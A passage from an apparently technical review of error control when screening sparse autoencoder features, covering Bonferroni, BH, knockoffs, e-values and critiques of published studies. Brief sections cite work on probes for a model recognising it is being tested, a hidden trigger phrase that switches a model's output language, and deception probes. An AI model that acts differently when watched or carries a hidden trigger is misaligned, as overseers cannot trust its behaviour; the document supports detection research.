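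The tests can still disagree on a particular set of p-values when $\alpha$ is small. Dividing the 200 graded p-values by 50 gives a combined p-value of 0.0016 for Bonferroni and Simes but about 0.0003 for the HMP, so at $\alpha = 0.001$ only the HMP rejects, as before. The theorem implies that, as $\alpha$ shrinks, such screens become rare relative to those in which Bonferroni also rejects, unless the p-values are strongly related in the tail.

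A team has to choose its test before it knows whether the evidence is concentrated in one feature or spread across many. If it runs several tests and reports whichever one rejects, its error rate can exceed 5%. For a behaviour that probably has one dedicated feature, Bonferroni or BH is the natural choice, and Bonferroni can also identify the feature. For a behaviour likely to involve many features of varying strength, the HMP is more likely to support a claim about the dictionary or a group of features.

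A team with no such expectation can split the 5% and run Bonferroni and the calibrated HMP at 2.5% each. It would still reject the global null in the graded screen, where the HMP gives 0.015, but would miss the association in the single-feature screen, where 0.041 and 0.045 are both above 0.025.

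## How published studies have controlled errors among features

No published study appears to have used the HMP or the CCT on SAE features, which is why the comparison in the previous section had to rely on made-up p-values. The closest uses combine p-values for other purposes. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) describes the HMP as a way to check programs that are supposed to draw uniform random samples. It compares the HMP directly with $\alpha$, the shortcut that makes the test too lenient at 0.05 when there are many tests. *You've Changed* (2025) looks for signs that someone has modified a language model by comparing properties of its texts, and combines the results with Fisher's method, whose statistic is

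$$\Psi = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i.$$

With $k$ independent tests and no real effects, Fisher's statistic $\Psi$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. Fisher's method is good at detecting weak evidence spread over independent tests, but it would be unsafe for a dictionary. If 16,384 features all had the same p-value, the method would reject the null hypothesis of no real effects at the 5% level whenever that p-value was below 0.36.

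*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) computes two p-values for each neuron-concept pair and applies a Bonferroni correction to the smaller one, so it combines two measures of the same neuron rather than results from many neurons. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues make claims about groups of features, but they test each family of related features as a single object instead of combining p-values.

### Selection by ranking

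Some studies choose features without controlling any error rate. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) keeps the 16 to 256 features whose standardised activations differ most between two classes of text. It then fits several classifiers and ranks each feature by its median position across the fits. This makes the ranking less dependent on any one fit but doesn't guard against chance patterns in the labelled texts, because a feature that matches the labels by luck can rank high in every fit.

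*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) points out a flaw in another score, which divides the frequency of a token where a feature fires by its frequency overall. Suppose a feature fires $F$ times in a text of $N$ tokens and catches all $c$ occurrences of a rare token. The score is then

$$\frac{c/F}{c/N} = \frac{N}{F},$$

which doesn't depend on $c$. With 100 firings in 100,000 tokens, the score is 1,000 whether the token occurs once or three times. But 100 random firings would catch a single occurrence with probability 0.001, and all three with probability of about $10^{-9}$. A p-value would separate these cases. The study limits the damage by choosing features on one part of its 1,200 text sequences and judging them on another.

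### What the corrections counted

Four studies that corrected for multiple tests did so over very different sets of tests. *VFUSE* and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* corrected for every feature in a dictionary. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, corrected for a short list of descriptions that they had derived from features. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?*, corrected for hypotheses about the geometry of gene embeddings, which did not involve an SAE.

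| Study | Tests counted | Correction at 0.05 | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VFUSE* | 12,288 features in each layer | BH | About 70 in an early layer, 340 in a later one |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | 24,576 features | Holm | 146 |
| Movva and colleagues | 20 descriptions for each of three data sets | Bonferroni | 15 for each data set |
| Kendiukhov | 141 hypotheses | BH | 84 |
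| Kendiukhov | 141 hypotheses | Bonferroni | 67 |

*VFUSE* ran BH separately on each layer instead of once across all layers. This makes little difference here because the best feature had an adjusted p-value of about $10^{-13}$. If BH's guarantee holds, about 17 of the 340 features in the longest list would be false discoveries on average.

The Holm result is harder to interpret. GPT-2 Small had to supply the recipient's name in 300 short prompts in which one person gives another an object. It failed on 61, and the audit compared each feature's activation between failures and successes. However, 42 of the failures came from the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". Excluding those prompts reduced the number of features that passed from 146 to five, although the tests also had less power because only 19 failures remained.

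The prompts used only eight objects. If failures are concentrated on one object, an unrelated feature that fires on only one object still has a one in eight chance of matching it. The top feature's corrected p-value was below $10^{-10}$, but it was calculated as if the 45 prompts were independent. The Holm correction accounts for the number of features, not for dependence among prompts. A small corrected p-value also doesn't make the ranking stable. In five runs with different random seeds, four different features came first.

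Movva and colleagues split their data to avoid correcting for a whole dictionary of features. They trained SAEs with about 1,000 features on numerical representations of headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. For each data set, they used a penalised regression on the training texts to pick 20 features that predicted an outcome, such as clicks or the speaker's party. One language model then wrote a description of each feature, and another marked which held-out texts fitted it. They put all 20 descriptions in one regression on those texts and tested whether each helped to predict the outcome.

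The Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and 45 of the 60 descriptions met it. With the best of three other methods, 24 did. Correcting for 20 tests instead of 1,000 is valid because the held-out texts were not used in the selection. However, each data set has its own 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false claim across all three could be as high as 15%. A threshold of 0.00083 for all 60 descriptions would limit this chance to 5%.

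The final tests also evaluate the descriptions rather than the features. A feature that is really associated with the outcome can still fail because its description is poor or overlaps with another description in the regression. Carlson argues instead for testing the full, high-dimensional set of generated hypotheses.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) tests 98,304 ordinary neurons for differences between original and AI-written prose, using a Bonferroni threshold of about $10^{-8}$, and examines the 500 with the largest effects. If all 500 passed the test, choosing them by effect size needs no further correction, whereas choosing a subset of a BH list this way would need one.

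### When 84 of 141 hypotheses pass

Kendiukhov's study shows how much the result of a correction depends on the p-values used. Over 52 rounds, an AI system proposed and tested hypotheses about two models of gene activity, using earlier results to choose new hypotheses. Kendiukhov later assigned one p-value to each hypothesis and applied both corrections. Of 18 headline findings, 15 passed both and three passed only BH.

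Many hypotheses had no direct p-value. For these, Kendiukhov counted how many runs beat the 95th percentile of a null model and compared the count with a binomial distribution, assuming each run had a 5% chance of success. For example, three successes in nine runs give a p-value of 0.008, which is below the BH cut-off of about 0.030. But the runs reuse the same models and overlapping data, so they tend to succeed together, which makes the binomial p-value too small.

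The study's own verdicts were much less favourable than the BH result. Its tally of 111 hypotheses lists about 27 as positive, 21 as inconclusive and 63 as negative. Even if all 30 hypotheses outside this tally passed BH, at least 54 of the 111 must also have passed, which is more than the 48 or so listed as positive or inconclusive. Some hypotheses listed as negative must therefore have passed BH.

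Fewer than 15 of the 141 hypotheses passed the strictest check, which required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null model at once. This audit was one of the 141, and it passed the Bonferroni correction even though its average margin was negative.

Kendiukhov considers the corrections conservative because later hypotheses refine earlier ones, making the tests positively dependent. Positive dependence makes Bonferroni conservative only if each p-value is valid, and a p-value isn't valid when the hypothesis was designed around a pattern already seen in the same data. The better evidence comes from kidney tissue, which the AI system had never used. One distance measure replicated strongly there, while a test for loops in the embeddings was significant in 6 of 12 layers, compared with 11 or 12 in the original tissues.

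### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar controlled the FDR for SAE features without p-values. The method gives each feature $X_j$ a synthetic copy, or knockoff, $\tilde{X}_j$. The copies have to meet two conditions:

- Swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
- Given the original features, the copies are independent of the label.

A classifier then receives the features and copies together, and each feature gets the score

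$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ are the coefficients of the feature and its copy. A feature that adds nothing about the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of scores at or below $-t$, call it $N_-(t)$, therefore estimates how many unassociated features score $t$ or more. With $N_+(t)$ for the number of all features that score $t$ or more, the knockoff+ rule finds the smallest $t$ for which

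$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t)$$

and selects every feature with a score of at least $t$.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 features, too many to estimate their covariances stably from so few sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the largest average activation. This filter is safe because it ignores the labels, but the results don't cover the other 98% of the dictionary. At $q = 0.1$ the rule selected 129 features. It allows a list that long only if at most 11 features have scores at least as far below zero as the selection cutoff is above it.

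Unlike an ordinary screen, knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the label once the other features are known. If two coffee features always fire together, neither adds information beyond the other, so both count as null even if coffee is strongly associated with the label. Knockoffs are therefore suitable for finding features with distinct information, but they are a poor guide to whether any feature tracks the behaviour.

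The FDR guarantee holds under any dependence among features, but only if the copies have the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same means and approximately the same covariances as the real activations. One of the top features fires on only 5.2% of sentences and is exactly zero on the rest. Its copy is almost never zero and is often negative, so swapping the two would visibly change the data.

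For features that fire on hundreds of sentences, this may matter less than it seems, because a coefficient in a linear classifier depends mainly on means and covariances. Nonlinear relations are a bigger concern. If one feature fires only when another does, a normally distributed copy can't reproduce that pattern, and the original may score higher than its copy without adding any information about the label. The size of this error is unknown, so 10% is a target rather than a proven bound.

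Near-duplicates can also reduce the method's power. Enkhbayar's construction uses a single number $s$ to set how much every copy differs from its original, and $s$ can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix. One pair of nearly identical features makes that eigenvalue small, so all 512 copies closely resemble their originals.

Enkhbayar used one random seed. Because the copies are random, a second draw could produce a different list from the same sentences. Repeating the analysis with other seeds would show which of the 129 features appear consistently.

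The reported accuracy of 77.4% is weak support for the selection because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. The paper's text attributes it to a classifier with all 512 features and their copies, while a figure caption attributes it to the selected features alone. The difference matters because an ordinary linear classifier with 1,024 columns would fit random labels on 4,096 sentences with about 72% accuracy, although the penalty Enkhbayar used would lower that. With 129 columns chosen in advance, it would reach about 57%.

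Enkhbayar also concluded that the 75% of features left unselected are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can miss the threshold and still have a real association. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. If unassociated features are equally likely to score above or below zero, about 180 of the positive scores are due to chance and roughly 150 reflect real associations. By this rough estimate, the list of 129 selected features missed a few dozen. Enkhbayar described the features with the most negative scores as actively misleading, but unassociated features should produce such scores, and the method uses them to set its threshold.

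### E-values and ablation

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026), from the ICML machine-learning conference, uses e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic $E$ whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. The probability that $E \ge 1/\alpha$ under the null is at most $\alpha$, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

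The e-BH procedure turns a set of e-values into a list. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, set it out as follows. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$E_{(k)} \ge \frac{L}{qk},$$

and reject the null hypotheses of the top $k$. This controls the FDR under any dependence, and the proof is short. If e-BH rejects $R$ hypotheses, each of them has $E_i \ge L/(qR)$, so $1/R \le qE_i/L$. Adding up the false rejections gives

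$$\frac{V}{R} \le \frac{q}{L} \sum_{i:\,H_i \text{ true}} E_i,$$

and the right-hand side has an expected value of at most $qL_0/L$. Expected values add up regardless of dependence, so e-BH needs neither PRDS nor Benjamini and Yekutieli's factor of 10.3.

The same property gives a simple global test. An average of e-values is itself an e-value, regardless of how the features are correlated, so a team can reject the global null when the average reaches 20. The reciprocal of the HMP is also an average, but its terms $1/p_i$ have an infinite mean under the null hypothesis, so they aren't e-values.

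Converting ordinary p-values into e-values loses a lot of power. One valid conversion is $E = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. e-BH requires an e-value of 327,680 to list a single feature out of 16,384 at $q = 0.05$, which corresponds to a p-value of $2.3 \times 10^{-12}$ under this conversion. Bonferroni requires a p-value of only $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$. E-values are more useful when a team builds them directly from an experiment.

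Khera builds e-values from ablations, which remove a feature's contribution and compare the model's behaviour with and without it, and accumulates the evidence from prompt to prompt. For example, if removing an irrelevant feature is equally likely to help or hurt the model's answer, a team can start with $E = 1$ and multiply it by 1.5 whenever the removal hurts and by 0.5 whenever it helps. The expected multiplier is 1 for an irrelevant feature, so $E$ remains a valid e-value at every step. If the removal hurts on 80% of prompts, $E$ typically passes 1,780 after about 40 prompts, which is enough to list one feature out of 89 at $q = 0.05$. The team can check the result after every prompt and stop at any point, whereas doing so with an ordinary p-value would inflate the error rate.

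On a synthetic task where Khera knew the right answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target of 5%. On GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion task from the failure audit, it selected six of 89 candidate features, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with a normal distribution selected none.

That comparison doesn't show that e-values are generally more powerful, because the two methods test different hypotheses. An ablation tests whether the model's output depends on a feature, while a knockoff score measures what the feature adds to the prediction of a label. The knockoff+ rule also has a minimum list length. The left-hand side of its condition is at least 1, so at $q = 0.05$ it selects either no features or at least 20. If Khera used that rule at 5%, it could not have returned a list of six, however strong the evidence.

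Ablations take more computation than screening stored activations because the model has to run again for each feature and prompt. Testing 89 features on 300 prompts takes 26,700 runs, while testing a dictionary of 16,384 features would take 4.9 million. Lin and colleagues reduce this computation by using the evidence so far to choose which hypothesis to test next. Their method stops testing hypotheses it has already rejected and never withdraws a discovery. Guo and colleagues, who compare feature scores with interventions, cite another method, which tests causal claims and allows testing to stop at any time.

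### Features in safety assessments

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), an informal collection of research notes, describes how the company's researchers usually find features for safety work. They start with transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way and look for important active features, such as those for distress or for recognising a test. They then use these features to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the model produced its answer. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, they used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. The note on this work mentions no p-values and no correction for the number of features examined.

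That is a reasonable way to find leads, but a system card would need an error rate to claim that a feature is associated with a behaviour. Testing the chosen features on fresh transcripts, as Movva and colleagues did with held-out texts, would provide one.

The same note introduces an SAE that averages activations over a whole turn of conversation before breaking them into features. With 80 active features per token, an ordinary SAE produces 24,000 activations for a 300-token turn, while this one produces 80. An AI judge preferred its features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but ordinary features were better at telling one turn from another (95% against 74%). Averaging also helps avoid counting tokens as independent samples. It doesn't reduce the number of features in the dictionary, so screening all of them would need the same correction.

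## What a rejected null hypothesis says about representation

If a screen's error rate is exact and the test rejects, the team can claim that the activation of some feature is associated with the label, among prompts like the ones it sampled. "The model represents toxicity" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the model has learned something about toxicity itself, rather than about words or formats that tend to accompany it, and usually also that the model uses what it has learned. Correcting for 16,384 tests doesn't provide evidence for the stronger claim.

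### Prompts that differ in more than the behaviour

If the toxic texts come from a web forum and the clean ones from an encyclopedia, features for slang and first-person pronouns will be associated with the label. These are true discoveries under BH or any other procedure, because the associations are real in that population of prompts.

Small differences in how a prompt is presented can change many of the features it activates. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a prompt with a format wrapper and the same prompt without it had only 38% of their active features in common. Adding irrelevant context had nearly the same effect. If one class of prompts has the wrapper more often than the other, a screen will probably reject the global null for that reason alone.

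*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that seem to detect when a model is being tested. These probes are simple classifiers applied to the model's activations. If the test prompts look like benchmark questions and the other prompts look like casual chat, a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone. The study therefore added casual-looking tests and benchmark-style ordinary requests, so that format no longer predicted whether a prompt was a test.

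Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to track reasoning. In each of 22 configurations, they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and non-reasoning text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into non-reasoning text. Between 45% and 90% of the features activated. They judged each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens, which raises these figures somewhat. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature passed all the tests, although all of them had separated the original two sets of text.

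It is best to remove such differences when writing the prompts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built prompts about subject-verb agreement in which changing the subject from singular to plural requires a different verb, while changing another noun does not. The compared prompts have the same number of tokens, with matching words in the same positions. The study also used separate templates and words for selecting features and for testing them. This is stricter than splitting one data set at random, which would leave the same accidental cues in both halves.

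A third class of prompts can also help identify what a feature represents. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for features that detect a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model switch from English to French or German. It compared the triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests, because a feature that fires on both may represent French rather than the trigger.

If the prompts already exist, a team can match them on other variables before comparing the classes. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched events on variables such as brightness and pulse count, the AUROC of their leading feature fell from 0.91 to 0.79. The AUROC of a second feature rose from 0.69 to 0.84, so matching can also reveal an association that other differences were hiding.

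Control labels can show which differences between prompts a feature tracks. In a toxicity screen, the team could label the same prompts by source or by whether they contain a swear word, and run the screen again. If a feature's association with toxicity disappears among prompts without swear words, the feature probably tracks swearing.

### Testing for more than a trivial difference

Two sets of prompts almost always differ in more than their label, so a screen with enough prompts will nearly always reject the global null. Suppose a feature fires on 11% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.505. With 2,000 texts per class, the screen will usually miss this difference, but with 57,000 per class, the feature has an 80% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features.

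A team should therefore report effect sizes with p-values. One common measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference in mean activation between the classes divided by the standard deviation within them. For this feature, it is 0.03 if we record only whether the feature fires. The screen tends to overestimate effect sizes for the features it selects, so the team should estimate them again on new prompts.

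It can also change the null hypothesis. Instead of no association, let $H_i$ be the hypothesis that feature $i$ fires at most twice as often on toxic texts as on clean ones. For a rare feature and balanced classes, each firing then has a probability of at most about 2/3 of being on a toxic text. If $a$ of the $k$ firings are on toxic texts, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{j=a}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k-j}.$$

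A feature that fires only on toxic texts now needs 32 firings to pass the Bonferroni threshold, up from 19 under the usual null. More data won't make the feature with rates of 11% and 10% significant, because its null hypothesis is true. A ratio suits rare features better than a difference in firing rates, since a feature that fires on 1% of toxic texts and no clean ones has a difference of only one percentage point.

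Bonferroni and Holm can use these p-values as they are, and so can BH under its usual conditions on dependence. The CCT can't, because features with no association now have p-values extremely close to 1 (within $10^{-11}$ of 1 for a feature that fires on 200 toxic and 200 clean texts). Shuffling the labels doesn't calibrate this test either, because it simulates no association rather than a small one.

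### The same screen on an untrained model

A feature can be associated with a label even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, another language model could describe what activated these features about as accurately as it could for features from trained models. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike those of trained models, didn't become more complex in later layers.

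An untrained network still passes along information about which words are in its input. If toxic and non-toxic texts contain different words, some of its features will be associated with toxicity. A multiple-testing correction should remove the weak correlations found in the earlier experiment on untrained BERT, but no correction removes an association that comes from a real difference in wording.

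Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature responded to a random direction that training could not change. They picked the best feature for each concept, such as sentiment or a text's language. In one comparison, that feature's accuracy was 0.65, against 0.70 for an ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. They explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Multiple-testing corrections don't address this kind of chance, because a random direction can have a real association with sentiment that will persist on new prompts.

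To support a claim that training produced a representation, a team can run the same screen on a randomly initialised copy of the model, with an SAE trained on that copy, and compare the strongest associations on held-out prompts. Karvonen and colleagues report that SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B generally scored significantly higher on their benchmark than SAEs for a random version, with one exception. They advise caution because most of their measures were designed for comparing SAEs on the same model.

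### Whether the model uses the feature

The model may also carry information that it doesn't use. Guo and colleagues proved that the evidence from a screen can't, in general, predict what happens when someone changes a feature's activation.

Let $H$ be the activations for a prompt and $F(H)$ the model's output, here the log-probability of the correct answer. Making a small fixed change $\Delta$ to the activations changes the output by about $\Delta^{\top}\nabla F(H)$, where $\nabla F$ is the gradient. Suppose the activations in the data differ from one another only along certain directions, and let $\zeta$ be perpendicular to all of them. With $x_1$ as one of the observed activations, define a second possible model by

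$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so both models give the same outputs on the data and therefore the same correlations and p-values. But the effect of $\Delta$ differs between them by $\zeta^{\top}\Delta$. If $\Delta$ has any component outside the observed directions, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this difference any number, so the data don't determine even the sign of the effect.

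Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient directly. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients with those from a linear probe, which relates the output to the feature's activation at the final token. They then ablated single features and checked whether the output changed in the direction each method had predicted.

| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign | Probe predicted almost no change, but the gradient did not |
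|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the final token, where many features never fire, so it predicts zero for them even though ablating them at earlier tokens can change the answer. Its low figures therefore don't mean that it usually predicted the wrong sign.

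The experiment also shows that a feature's rank in a screen may be a poor indicator of its effect. For a task about the languages of countries, 39 features of Gemma-2-9B passed a BH screen based on a measure of feature importance. On a prompt about Turkey, ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results are consistent with it. In every combination of model and task, groups of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on held-out prompts than groups chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes.

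A screen's error rates still hold, because its p-values test for association with a label. Guo and colleagues consider such scores useful for finding candidates. But the results rule out treating a small p-value as evidence that steering or ablating a feature will have a particular effect. The experiments used short prompts with known answers, so they don't show how large the gap between association and effect is for a behaviour such as deception. A team can screen for candidates and then ablate them, using e-values if it wants an error rate for the second step.

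Whether a model uses a feature also depends on which output the team measures. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that removing their leading feature changed the error in a neutrino's predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing an unrelated feature. But the part of the model trained to estimate the size of that error did depend on the leading feature. Another feature had failed their tests as an indicator of brightness, yet removing it increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees.

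### Null controls and inert features

Null controls are artificial features that should fail a test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used them to check labels based on the token-frequency score discussed earlier. A token counted as a feature's label only if the feature scored above 4. All 16 null features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features, failed this test.

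The study then ablated real features that had passed. A feature counted as supported if this made the model clearly worse at predicting the feature's own token than at predicting others. Of 405 features, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. So the labels contained real information about what the features do, but more than half lacked support from this test, even though the labelling method had rejected every null feature.

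The null features were easy to reject. Even the most realistic ones, noisy copies of real features, scored at most 1.2 against a threshold of 4, while the originals scored at least 137. The ablation test may also have missed real effects, so the researchers checked it by ablating directions that should strongly affect the chosen token. The test detected 90% of these directions in the two SAEs for the smaller model, but in the larger model they often had the wrong effect and could not serve as a check. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% were supported, and 30% were supported by neither activation nor ablation. A failed ablation test is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no role.

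Shuffling the labels is also a null control. It can show that a screen rarely rejects when no feature is associated with the behaviour, but it doesn't test what a selected feature represents.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested a different shortcut, which is to identify a feature by its decoder direction. Bal trained a small artificial model with 22 well-represented concepts, so the correct directions were known, and matched each concept to the SAE feature with the closest direction. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired when their concept was present, compared with 2 (9%) in a good SAE.

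The paper's abstract applies the 77% figure to matches that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but the text identifies only one of the 17 as passing. In a later run with more reproducible code, 3 of the 18 matches above the threshold never fired in the poor SAE, and 2 of 22 never fired in the good one. An audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 Small found one such feature among seven matches, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

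The two failures in the good SAE happened because the model had stored pairs of concepts as opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. A feature's activation can't be negative, so it fired for one concept and never for the other, even though its direction matched both almost perfectly. Forcing the activation to a negative value still steered the model towards the other concept.

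A screen based on activations avoids this mistake because it can't select a feature that never fires. But it could easily miss the second concept in such a pair, even though the model represents both.

### When the screen finds nothing

A screen may fail to reject simply because it had too few prompts. To claim that no feature has more than a small association with the label, a team has to show for every feature that the effect is below a stated limit. It can test each feature at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If some feature does exceed the limit, the team makes a false claim only when that feature's test wrongly puts it below the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time.

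The difficulty is that all 16,384 tests must succeed. Suppose every feature fires independently on 10% of prompts in both classes. With 2,000 prompts per class, the largest chance difference among the features is typically about 4.1 standard errors, and ruling out a true difference above the limit takes another 1.6. The team can usually rule out only differences of more than about 5.4 percentage points. Lowering the limit to two points would take about 15,000 prompts per class.

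Even a large screen can only find features that are in the SAE's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Three kinds recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. For the same reason, an SAE could lack a feature for a behaviour that rarely appears in its training text.

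Information may also be spread over too many directions for any single feature to capture. Ma and colleagues analysed an idealised SAE whose directions fit the activations perfectly and whose training penalises the size of its activations. Suppose part of the activation has average squared length $b^2$, spread evenly over $m$ directions. With penalty $\lambda$, the average squared length that the SAE retains from this part is at most

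$$b^2 \cdot \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \quad \text{where } u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For $\lambda = b/2$, the SAE can retain at most 29% when $m$ is 25, and only 1.4% when $m$ is 100. If a behaviour comes with a single telltale word, the SAE may keep the word and lose most of the rest.

This is a practical concern in the neutrino model, where no single feature passed the tests for predicting the error in a neutrino's direction, but a linear probe on all the activations predicted it with an AUROC of 0.925. The second layer's SAE had a feature for depth in the detector with an AUROC of 0.986, but no depth feature passed in the final layer's SAE.

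When a screen finds nothing, the team should therefore train a probe on the model's original activations and test it on held-out prompts. For deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that probes on the original activations of Gemma-2-27B generally did as well as probes on SAE features or slightly better. If the probe succeeds where the screen failed, the layer contains information about the label that the screen couldn't find in any single feature. The probe's success is still only an association, so it needs the same checks for differences in wording and format. If the probe fails, the information may be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The prompts may also have failed to produce the behaviour, which the team can check by reading the model's answers.
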